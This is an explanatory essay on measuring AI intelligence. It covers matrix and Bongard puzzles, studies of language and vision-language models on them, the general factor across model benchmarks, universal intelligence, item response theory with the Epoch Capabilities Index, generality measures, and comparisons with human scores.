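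The most tempting wrong answer is five black circles, because the cells to the left of the gap and above it both contain circles. The shade and number are right, but row 3 would then contain circles twice and no squares, while both complete rows contain all three shapes. A solver who checks each feature separately will reject this answer, but one who never finds the shape rule has to guess between squares, circles and triangles, and will be right about a third of the time if all three are among the options.

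The eight visible cells don't prove what the ninth must be. Someone could defend five black circles as the answer with a rule that treats the last row as an exception. Test makers count the simplest rule that fits as correct, and people usually agree on which rule that is. This agreement makes the scoring veridical, in Gignac and Szodorai's sense.

### Raven's matrices and Bongard problems

The British psychologist John Raven published the first well-known set of matrix problems in 1938. Raven wanted to measure the ability to make sense of complex material separately from the ability to store and reproduce information. The standard version of Raven's Progressive Matrices has five sets of problems, 60 in total, and the problems get harder within each set. The advanced version has 48 problems. The problems contain no words, so examiners can use them with people who speak different languages.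 From 1942, every recruit to the British armed forces took a 20-minute version.

These problems demand more than sorting because no single cell shows the rule. A sorter can recognise a cat from one photograph, but a solver can't interpret a cell with four grey circles without comparing it with its neighbours. The solver also has to keep several rules apart and then combine them to work out the missing picture. Familiarity can spoil the test for people, much as contamination can for AI. Raven's problems were so well known by the 1990s that new parallel versions came out in 1998.

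The Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard devised another kind of puzzle as a challenge for machine vision. A Bongard problem shows six pictures on the left and six on the right, and the solver must find a rule that holds for every picture on one side and for none on the other. For example, each picture on the left might contain an outline with a dot inside it, and each picture on the right an outline with a dot outside it. The outlines vary in size and shape, and the solver has to realise that neither matters.

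A sorting program could learn to tell "inside" from "outside" given enough labelled pictures, but a Bongard problem provides only twelve pictures without naming the categories, and the next problem has a different rule. *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) notes that the solver must also put the rule into words. This matters for scoring because a solver who only had to assign a new picture to the left or right would be correct half the time by guessing.

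*Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) separately tests two skills that these puzzles combine: classifying the pictures when given the rule, and finding the rule. It tests them in vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. A model that succeeds only when given the rule can see the relevant feature but can't work out that it is relevant.

### Digit matrices

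In 2022, Webb and colleagues tested GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. It could not process images, so they rewrote Raven's format in digits. One of the simplest problems has the rows [2] [3] [4], then [3] [4] [5], then [4] [5] [ ], and the answer is 6. Others repeat a digit, rearrange a set of three digits, or use logic, as when one cell contains every digit found in the other two cells of its row. Problems with several rules have several digits in each cell, and each rule governs one position.

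The worked problem above would look like this if the digits stood for number, shade (white 1, grey 2, black 3) and shape (circle 1, square 2, triangle 3):

[1 1 1] [2 1 2] [3 1 3]
[2 2 2] [3 2 3] [4 2 1]
[3 3 3] [4 3 1] [ ? ]

The answer is [5 3 2]. The rules are the same, but the solver no longer has to notice that shade is a feature or count any shapes, because the translation already encodes the shade and the number of shapes.

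Webb and colleagues gave these problems to GPT-3 and to 40 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 received no instructions or solved examples, yet it beat the students' average on every type of problem. When both had to produce their own answers, GPT-3's odds of being right were 1.88 times the students' odds. On a problem that half the students solved, this would mean a success rate of about 65 percent for GPT-3. When both chose from a set of answers, the odds ratio was 6.27. GPT-3 did not beat the best student, who solved every problem.

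GPT-3 and the students also tended to do worse on the same problems. Both scored lower when digits rose or fell in steps, when a problem combined more kinds of rule, and when the digits in a logic problem did not line up. Webb and colleagues took this as a sign of a human-like process. The evidence is thin, because the correlation between the two sets of scores across types of problem was only 0.39, which accounts for about 15 percent of the variation. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, use the digit matrices as their main example of the wider problem that a model can reproduce human behaviour by a quite different mechanism. They recommend comparing several models, or altered versions of one, to find out which parts of a system produce the resemblance.

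The digit matrices are still decent evidence that GPT-3 could find rules in text. People scored about the same on them as another group had on Raven's pictures, which suggests that reading the pictures adds very little difficulty for people, though it may add a great deal for a model.

### Raven-type problems as images and as text

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use on people, including Raven's matrices. The image version has 140 problems, 20 in each of seven layouts, with eight options per problem. For the text version, a program generated 200 matrices whose cells contain strings of characters. In one row, the strings might grow from three characters to five to seven. The models answered the text problems both by choosing from eight options and by writing their own string.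 A checking program accepted any string that followed the matrix's rules.

| Solver | Text, eight options | Text, own answer | Images, eight options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 48.5% | 57.0% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.5% | 46.0% | 40.0% |
| GLM 4.6V | 32.0% | 17.0% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% | 20.7% |
| o4-Mini | 45.0% | 41.0% | 20.7% |
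| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 56.0% | 18.6% |
| GLM 4.5V | 3.5% | 0.0% | 12.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.5% | 49.5% | 10.0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% | 8.6% |
| Human average | no figure | no figure | 81.4% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | near 0% | 12.5% |

The makers of the image set reported the human average of 81.4 percent, so the people and the models did not take the test under the same conditions, but the gap in scores is too large for that to explain. With 140 problems, the margin of error on the best model's 49.3 percent is about 8 points. The two Grok models did no better than guessing. A later breakdown by layout implies slightly higher image scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast, by at most four points each.

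Seven of the ten models did worse on images than on text with options. It is tempting to conclude that these models can reason but can't see. To solve a matrix of pictures, a model must read the pictures and then find the rule, so roughly

P(correct) = P(reads every picture correctly) × P(finds the answer, given a correct reading)

Small errors in reading the pictures add up quickly. A model that reads each picture correctly 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, will read all eight cells correctly in 0.95⁸ ≈ 66 percent of problems. If it must also read the eight options, the figure drops to 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 44 percent. Ignoring lucky guesses, it would then get most problems wrong even if its reasoning were perfect.

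But the text problems also use different rules from the image problems, such as the number of vowels in a string or the order of its characters. Language models process text in chunks that often contain several letters, which makes counting letters hard for them, so the text version may understate how well a model reasons. People struggled with it too. Nine volunteers who tried 15 problems in each text format scored above chance but far below full marks, and they rated the mental effort at 6.5 out of 7. The gap between the two columns therefore reflects differences in both format and rules.

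Haznitrama and colleagues also gave the models hints about the kinds of pattern to look for, and found no significant improvement. They conclude that the weakness lies in abstract reasoning itself. This is reasonable for the text problems, but a hint about patterns would not help a model that had misread the shapes in an image. In some of the written reasoning, models described visual features that were not in the picture.

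A clean test would show a model the same content in two formats, and *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) comes close. It tested models from three families on images of partly filled grids, drawn either as text characters or as solid squares. The models read the characters well, but with squares their F1 scores fell by 34 to 54 points, to between 29 and 39. (F1 combines the share of filled cells that a model finds with the share of its reported cells that are filled, and 100 is perfect.) The task involved no rule, so this was a failure of perception. Models like these would struggle with Raven's pictures however well they reasoned.

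Poor vision is only part of the explanation. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), the model Qwen3-VL-32B solved about 10 percent of spatial puzzles from a text description, but only 2.8 percent when given both the text and a picture. The text still contained everything the model needed, so adding the picture must have made it perform worse.

*What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) measures weaknesses in perception and reasoning separately in 16 models, which had to learn a visual concept from one picture that fits it and a few that don't. To remove errors in perception, the researchers gave a model a correct written list of each picture's features. To remove errors in reasoning, they passed the model's own reading of the pictures to a program that reasons perfectly. The larger weakness is the one whose removal improves the score more. This was reasoning for the Qwen3-VL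 models and perception for most of the InternVL3.5 models. Gemma 4 31B was limited by perception at least as much as by reasoning, since it scored 0.849 with correct features and 0.793 with perfect reasoning. Two small models did worse with a correct written list than with the pictures, so text isn't always the easier format.

The low image scores accurately measure what a model can do with pictures, because a model that misreads a puzzle can't solve it. But they are poor evidence about whether the model can find rules. A text version is usually a fairer test of rule-finding, despite its own problems.

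Some newer models do much better on images. *VRIQ* (2026) includes abstract visual puzzles in five categories, among them matrices, sequences and finding the odd one out. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 70.9 percent across the categories, Claude Opus 5 47.0 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 41.3 percent. Seventeen less advanced models averaged 26.8 percent, which is close to guessing. Scores vary so much between models that a general statement about whether "AI" can solve visual puzzles is almost useless. The puzzles also differ from those of Haznitrama and colleagues, so the 70.9 percent can't be compared directly with the human score of 81.4 percent.

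Scores also vary by type of puzzle. *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?* (2026), a study of visual reasoning in Turkish, found that models did much better on visual puzzles than on abstract problems like those in IQ tests. The paper suggests that recognising visual patterns and discovering abstract rules are independent capacities. The difference in average scores doesn't establish this, because the abstract problems may simply have been harder. If the capacities were independent, models that did well on one type of problem would be no more likely than others to do well on the other.

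### "Mere pattern matching"

The claim that AI does "mere pattern matching" is hard to assess because people mean different things by it. If it means that a system finds regularities in examples and applies them, the claim is true but rules nothing out, since anyone who solved the worked matrix did the same.

Others mean that AI systems don't work the way people do. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models*, distinguish systems that only produce the same results as a mind from systems whose internal workings resemble it. They put language models in the first group and compare them with an aeroplane, which flies by a quite different mechanism from a bird. They may well be right, and this is a good reason not to treat a language model as a theory of human thought. But it is no reason to doubt what the model can do, since an aeroplane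 flies without flapping its wings.

The claim that a model only recognizes patterns bears on its capability when it predicts failure on new problems. If a model solves only problems that closely resemble its training data, its accuracy should drop sharply when someone changes how a problem looks but keeps the same rule. To check that the change doesn't make the problem harder in some other way, testers should also give both versions to people.

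Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran this test on the digit matrices. In one variant they moved the blank from the bottom-right corner to a random cell, and in another they replaced the digits with symbols. They tested about 300 people and two OpenAI models.

| Solver | Original digits | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
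| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

The moved-blank result strongly supports the objection. The rules were the same and people did slightly better than before, but GPT-4's score fell by 33 points. It had not misunderstood the format, because when asked where the blank was in a simple matrix, it was right nine times out of nine. But using symbols made almost no difference, which is evidence against the objection, because text with symbols would have looked even less like the training data. GPT-4 seems to have learned rules that worked for any symbols but depended on the answer coming last.

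Lewis and Mitchell also used letter puzzles with a scrambled alphabet. In a later experiment of this kind, the alphabet began x y l k w b f z t n j r q a. Suppose "x y l k" becomes "x y l w", and the solver must change "t n j r" in the same way. The rule is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In this alphabet q follows r, so the answer is "t n j q". A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet will write "t n j s". On the simplest problems, people averaged 75 percent correct across all the alphabets, and GPT-4 averaged 45 percent. People did about as well with strange alphabets as with the normal one, but the models did much worse.

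Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) had already responded to an earlier version of this finding in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that a scrambled alphabet forces a model to count positions in a list, which language models do badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to look up the positions of letters, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people. Of GPT-4's mistakes, 46 percent followed a valid but less abstract rule, compared with 39 percent of people's mistakes in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

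This is a good reply for the alphabet problems, because GPT-4 still had to find the rule itself and the code only did the counting. But people had no such help, so the test compares unaided people with a model that had code to count for it. Trouble with counting is also a poor explanation for the moved-blank results, since a three-by-three grid has little to count.

Newer models have made this part of the dispute largely outdated. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five models 1,200 scrambled-alphabet problems each. Half used neighbouring letters, and the harder half used letters two places apart.

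| Solver | Neighbouring letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |
| People, in an earlier study | not listed | 51.5% |

Four of the five models beat the human figure on the harder problems, but the objection fits some of the other results. GLM-5.3 lost half its accuracy when the spacing changed. Qwen3.8-27B scored 62.7 percent overall on the harder problems but only 3 percent on those that required replacing an out-of-place letter, which suggests it had not fully grasped the order of the alphabet. For GPT-5.4, a sceptic's best remaining argument is contamination. Long and colleagues used a single scrambled alphabet from a public set of problems, so it may have been in the training data by 2026. Using a new alphabet for every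 problem would be an easy way to check. The ARC-AGI tests similarly keep some of their visual puzzles secret.

The *VRIQ* results for the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, are also hard to reconcile with the objection. It scored 67.0 percent on puzzles made from natural images and 70.9 percent on abstract ones, so familiar content gave it no advantage. The less advanced models averaged 41.3 percent on the natural puzzles, 14.5 points more than on the abstract ones, as one would expect if they relied on familiar material.

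If reasoning is "mere" pattern matching whenever its accuracy depends on familiarity, then people do it too. Most people fail a logic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason when it is about letters and numbers, but solve the same puzzle when it is about checking who is old enough to drink. In Lewis and Mitchell's experiments, people coped with strange alphabets only while the problems were simple. When a problem added one more change, such as reversing the order of the letters, people averaged 36 percent, and they did substantially worse when it also used unfamiliar symbols. People were still much steadier than GPT-4 on easy variants, which was a real difference from the models of that time. But GPT-5.4 scored 97 percent on problems that people get right about half the time, which suggests that the difference no longer favours people, at least on this kind of puzzle.

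## Intelligence as a single quantity

GPT-5.4's score on letter puzzles indicates how well it would check a contract or repair a program only if scores on different tasks tend to be correlated. In people they are, which is the main reason a psychologist can summarize a long battery of tests as one IQ score. Summarizing a machine's abilities in a single number requires evidence that its scores are correlated in the same way.

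### g and factor analysis

In 1904, the British psychologist Charles Spearman found positive correlations between quite different mental tests, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. He thought a single general ability, known as the general factor or g, produced it. Factor analysis, the family of methods that grew out of this idea, replaces a set of correlated scores with fewer dimensions.

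Suppose that people take three tests and that every pair of tests correlates at 0.6:

| | Vocabulary | Matrices | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Matrices | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Arithmetic | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

If the scores are z-scores, each test has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3. In the simplest method, principal component analysis, the analyst looks for the weighted sum of the tests on which people differ most. All the correlations are equal here, so all three tests get the same weight. The variance of this sum is the first eigenvalue of the table, which in this case is just the total of any row:

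λ₁ = 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2

2.2 ÷ 3 = 73%

The first factor therefore carries 73 percent of the variance. The other two dimensions have a variance of 0.4 each, or about 13 percent.

Someone with z-scores of 1, 1 and 1 gets the same total as someone with 3, 0 and 0, although the second person is brilliant at one thing and average at the rest. Among people this hardly matters, because such uneven profiles are rare. If the scores follow a normal distribution, only about one person in 1,800 would have one. In a population where they were common, the total would leave out a lot about each member's abilities.

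The 73 percent also overstates how much the tests have in common. Even if three tests were uncorrelated, the first component would account for a third of the variance. With 12 tests that all correlate at 0.6, it would account for 63 percent. A stricter method, which counts only the variance that the tests share, gives 60 percent instead of 73 for the same three tests. Percentages from studies with different methods and numbers of tests are therefore only roughly comparable.

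None of this shows that g is a single mental capacity. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical regularity, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes it. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that psychometric g can exist without psychological g. If each test drew on ten small independent mental processes, and any two tests shared six of them, their scores would correlate at 0.6. An analyst who saw only the scores couldn't tell this from Spearman's explanation.

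Psychometric g is useful for comparing people. Krakauer cites research in which separately constructed test batteries produced versions of g that correlated above 0.95, so a person's rank depends very little on who chose the tests.

### A general factor across language models

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in language models. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies until 591 were left. Their 12 tests covered mathematics, history, medicine, ethics, reading and common sense. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests that people take.

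Some of this difference comes from the tests. A benchmark can have thousands of questions because a model doesn't get tired, and longer tests give more consistent scores. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests also covered a narrower range of tasks than human intelligence tests do, with no matrices, spatial puzzles or memory tasks. Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four separate abilities below the general factor, but found only one, a mixture of knowledge and reading.

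Newer studies have had similar results. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found a single factor. They concluded that models have something like a general capability and that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Krakauer had complete results on five benchmarks for only 19 models.

| Who took the tests | Number of tests | Variance in the general factor |
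|---|---|---|
| People, typical result | varies | 40–50% |
| 591 models (Ilić and Gignac) | 12 | 66% |
| 156 models (Haznitrama and colleagues) | 10 | 75% |
| 19 models (Krakauer) | 5 | 90% |
| The same 19, adjusted for release date | 5 | 77% |

The number of factors is less settled than the table suggests, because it depends on which tasks and models are analysed. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier analysis in which tasks correlated at only 0.56 on average and language modelling and reasoning emerged as separate factors.

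The general factor in language models' scores might reflect scale rather than a shared ability. Companies keep making models larger and training them on more data, which could raise every score together. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged 4 to 14 because older children have bigger feet and know more words.

Size explains part of the pattern. In Ilić and Gignac's data, a model's score on the general factor correlated at 0.54 with its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Size therefore accounts for a little over a quarter of the variation in scores, and most of the increase in scores came below 10 billion parameters. Krakauer tested the effect of time by calculating how far each model scored above or below the trend for its release date. After this adjustment, the general factor's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent, but every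 pair of benchmarks still correlated positively.

Release date is a poor stand-in for training, though. Two models released in the same month can differ enormously in computing power and data, and the better-funded one will probably score higher on every test. Ilić and Gignac could not get enough information about training to check this, so the rival explanation may well be right. The general factor could still be useful, because a summary can be accurate whatever causes the pattern. But if the pattern comes from companies using similar training methods, it could weaken when they specialise.

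Krakauer argues that this has already begun, because the factor's share fell from 92 percent among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 77 percent among those from the following six months. Each group has only seven models, so the evidence is weak. He also subtracts the general factor from the scores and finds that the remainders mostly correlate negatively, which he takes to mean that models gain one skill at the expense of another. But most of this negative correlation results from the subtraction itself. It leaves each model with remainders that must nearly cancel out, so a positive remainder on one benchmark requires a negative one on another. With five equally weighted benchmarks, the average correlation would be about −0.25 even without a trade-off, and Krakauer's average is −0.24.

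### Universal intelligence

Factor analysis starts from whatever tests people happen to have written. In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a definition that includes every possible test. In words, as Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, quote it, intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula is

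Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce, with total rewards of at most 1.
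- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 10 bits and weights of 1/8 and 1/1,024. Agent A earns 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0 in the harder one, for a total of 0.9/8 ≈ 0.113. Agent B earns 0.8 and 1.0, for a total of 0.8/8 + 1/1,024 ≈ 0.101. Agent A scores higher even though it fails completely in the harder environment. The full sum contains vast numbers of complex environments, so they matter more as a group than this example suggests, but each one has little weight.

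This definition is purely behavioural, since it uses only actions and rewards. It also places people, animals and programs on one scale without a norm group, which no IQ test can do.

Nobody can calculate this measure exactly. Confirming that a program is the shortest one that produces an environment requires knowing what every shorter program eventually does, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this. The sum also has infinitely many terms. These problems make the measure harder to use but don't refute it, because a quantity can be well defined and still need estimating. Legg and Joel Veness later estimated it by running simple agents in large numbers of randomly generated environments, with limits on running time.

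The dependence on a reference machine is a more serious problem. A program's length depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the abstract computer that runs it. Switching machines changes every K by no more than some fixed number of bits, which is harmless in many theoretical uses of Kolmogorov complexity. But here K is an exponent, so lowering it by 20 bits multiplies an environment's weight by about a million, which could turn a negligible environment into the main one. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed that a suitable choice of machine can bring almost any computable agent close to the highest possible score. Defenders can insist on a simple, natural machine, but then someone has to judge what is natural, and the definition was meant to avoid such judgements.

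### From single questions to the Epoch Capabilities Index

Test makers accept that they have to choose the questions, and concentrate on making results comparable between people who answered different ones. Their main tool is item response theory. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes it as a family of models that place a person on a continuum for a trait that nobody can observe directly, using the properties of the items as well as the answers. A common version uses a logistic curve:

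P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability and b is the difficulty of the question, on the same scale. The slope a measures how sharply the question separates people just below its difficulty from people just above it. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50 percent. With a slope of 1, it rises to 73 percent for someone one unit above the difficulty and to 88 percent for someone two units above. Testers can therefore compare the scores of two people who answered different questions, as long as they know how difficult the questions are.

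Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a close relative of this formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, in which a whole benchmark takes the place of a question:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the same logistic curve, C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. Ho and colleagues chose the values of C_m, D_b and α_b that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to 1,324 real scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

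A small example shows how this links benchmarks. Suppose both slopes are 1 and an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 73 percent on it, so its capability is 1. A middling model scores 88 percent on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 2, and 50 percent on a hard one, so the hard benchmark's difficulty is also 2. A new model scores 73 percent on the hard benchmark, so its capability is 3. That is two units above the old model, although the two never took the same test.

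Ho and colleagues used whole benchmarks because results on individual questions are often unavailable, so the grouping of questions into benchmarks affects the outcome. If a developer split one benchmark into two similar halves, its questions would count about twice as much.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them while halving the slopes. Epoch therefore fixes two points by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It describes the scale as linear, meaning that a ten-point increase should be equally impressive anywhere on it. This linearity depends on the choice of a logistic curve, because stretching the top of the scale and redrawing the curves to match would fit the data equally well.

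In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 on its index, beating the previous record of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. Small differences mean little, because the 90 percent interval for a single model can be five points wide, as it was for OpenAI's o1-mini. Epoch also refits the index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change after its release.

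ECI scores compare models only with each other, so they shouldn't be read as IQs, even though they look like high ones and Epoch compares the index to an IQ test. An ECI of 174 means 24 points above GPT-5, on a scale where GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An IQ of 174 would be far above the human average, but the ECI data include no people, so an ECI of 174 can't be placed above or below average human performance.

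An ECI value is easier to understand when translated back into benchmark scores. One version of GPT-5 mini has an ECI of 142. According to Epoch AI, it scored 78 percent on a mock version of a mathematics competition for American school students, but 19 percent on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems.

The index is least precise for models that nearly max out the available tests. The curve relating score to capability is steep near 50 percent and almost flat near 95 percent, so the same error in the score means roughly five times as much error in the estimated capability at 95 percent. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the index. A score on the steep part of the curve gave an estimate of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95 percent gave 176, give or take 4.

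### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that no scale of this kind could rank minds in general. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But there are countless goals and environments, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no principled way to list and weight them. If one sensible set of weights gives a system a score of 3.56, another equally sensible set will give a very different score. This is the reference-machine objection in plain words, and it applies to any average over tasks.

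Chilson and Schwitzgebel contrast familiar human intelligence with the strange intelligence of AI, which does some things far better than people and others far worse, sometimes within the same field. Their main example is image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers can change a picture in ways no person would notice and make a classifier call it something absurd. Later experiments showed that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. Many critics had taken the errors as proof that classifiers understand nothing, but people also have blind spots, such as optical illusions, and nobody concludes from these that people lack intelligence.

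This view is right that one bizarre failure doesn't show that a system is generally stupid, and that a high IQ score doesn't show that it is generally clever. The case against measuring intelligence on a single scale is weaker where it relies on the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that human abilities are largely separate, which is hard to reconcile with more than a century of positive correlations between mental tests. Test scores correlate even more strongly across language models, so a single number loses less information about them than Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest.

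However, those correlations come from comparing models with one another. They don't show that a model's profile resembles a person's. Here are some invented scores:

| | Coding | Picture puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 70 | 20 |
| Model 3 | 80 | 30 |
| Average person | 20 | 80 |

Coding and picture puzzle scores correlate perfectly across the three models, so one number is enough to rank them, and their order stays the same whatever weight each test gets. How they compare with the person depends on the weights. If coding counts double, Model 3 beats the person 63 to 40, but if picture puzzles count double, the person wins 60 to 47. Models can therefore show a strong general factor and still have a very strange intelligence.

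Real results look somewhat like this. Every model that Haznitrama and colleagues tested did far worse than people on picture matrices, while GPT-5.4 did far better than people on scrambled alphabets. An index like the ECI can rank the models fairly well, but where people ranked among them would depend largely on the weights.

Models also differ in ways that a single number doesn't show. Epoch publishes separate values for mathematics and software engineering, on the same scale as the overall ECI. A model with a 170 in mathematics has the mathematics scores expected of a model with an overall ECI of 170. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 overall at the time, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind overall but three points ahead in software engineering. According to Epoch AI,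 the best overall value has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores equals only about five months of progress.

The gaps can look larger in tests of professional work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. Someone who picked a programming assistant by the overall ranking could easily choose the wrong one.

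### Measuring generality instead

Dhar and colleagues propose measuring generality, meaning how well a model performs across a range of tasks, instead of intelligence. They argue that tests designed to detect intelligence don't predict what users care about. For example, the ARC-AGI puzzles are based on François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, but models that do well on them don't necessarily do well on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Dhar and colleagues also see no need for a hidden quantity called intelligence if scores correlate because the tasks have overlapping demands, which is essentially Thomson's argument applied to machines.

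Their basic measure is an average:

E_G(M) = the expected value of f_M(t), for tasks t drawn from Q

Here f_M(t) is the performance of model M on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is a probability distribution over tasks. This has the same form as universal intelligence, with Q in place of the weights 2^(−K). Someone still has to choose Q, so the problem of arbitrary weights remains, but nobody has to claim that Q is right for all purposes. A hospital can use the tasks its staff do, and a games studio can use different ones.

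An average can also hide how a model fails. One model might solve the easy tasks and fail the hard ones, while another fails easy and hard tasks at random. Dhar and colleagues therefore adopt a second measure from earlier work by José Hernández-Orallo and others. Let ψ(h) be the model's success rate on tasks of difficulty h, and let h̄ be the average difficulty of the tasks it solves. Then

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh and Γ = 1 ÷ S

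S is the spread of the model's successes over difficulty, and Γ is its generality. The table works this out for three imaginary models:

| | What the model solves | Γ |
|---|---|---|
| A | Every task up to difficulty 4, none above | 0.43 |
| B | Half the tasks at each difficulty up to 8, none above | 0.22 |
| C | Every task up to difficulty 2, none above | 1.22 |

A and B have the same total success, but A gets twice the generality because it is predictable, which seems right. But C gets nearly three times the generality of A, although A can do everything C can and more. A model can get a higher Γ by failing early, so Γ makes sense only when comparing models of similar capability, and anyone who uses it needs at least one other number.

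### What one number still predicts

The best evidence for a single number is that it predicts results that weren't used to calculate it. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take humans. Ho and colleagues used about 60 percent of the models with known time horizons to fit a line relating capability score to the logarithm of the horizon, then tested it on the rest. The capability score predicted 85 percent of the variation, compared with 75 percent for GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of science questions, and a median of 62 percent across 18 individual benchmarks. FrontierMath predicted 97 percent, but with data from only about ten models.

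The number also predicts scores on individual benchmarks reasonably well. On benchmarks where Ho and colleagues had more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81 percent of the variation on average. This is a weaker test, because the same scores helped to set the number. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Greg Burnham's separate analysis of much the same data found a second dimension with a similar pattern, which he named "Claudiness".

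A common scale is most useful for comparisons over several years, because individual benchmarks only distinguish models within a limited range of ability. GPT-2 and GPT-3 would both score about zero on FrontierMath, and recent models would all get nearly full marks on the tests that once separated those two. Ho and colleagues found that progress on their joint scale roughly doubled in speed around April 2024. They treat this finding cautiously, because their method also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations in which progress was steady.

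A high ECI does not guarantee good work, however. Hong tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI, on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The index can help an employer decide which model to try first, but the employer still has to test it on the job.

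## Placing a machine within the range of human ability

The Epoch index compares models only with one another, but companies and journalists often go further and call a system "human-level". That term is meaningful only if they specify which people the system is being compared with, on what task and under what conditions.

Suppose that a system gets 29 out of 40 on a physics test. The table shows how it would rank in three groups of people, using invented averages and assuming that scores follow a normal curve:

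| Comparison group | Mean | Standard deviation | System's z-score | System's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 17 | 5 | 2.4 | 99th |
| Physics graduates | 29 | 4 | 0 | 50th |
| Physics lecturers | 35 | 3 | −2 | 2nd |

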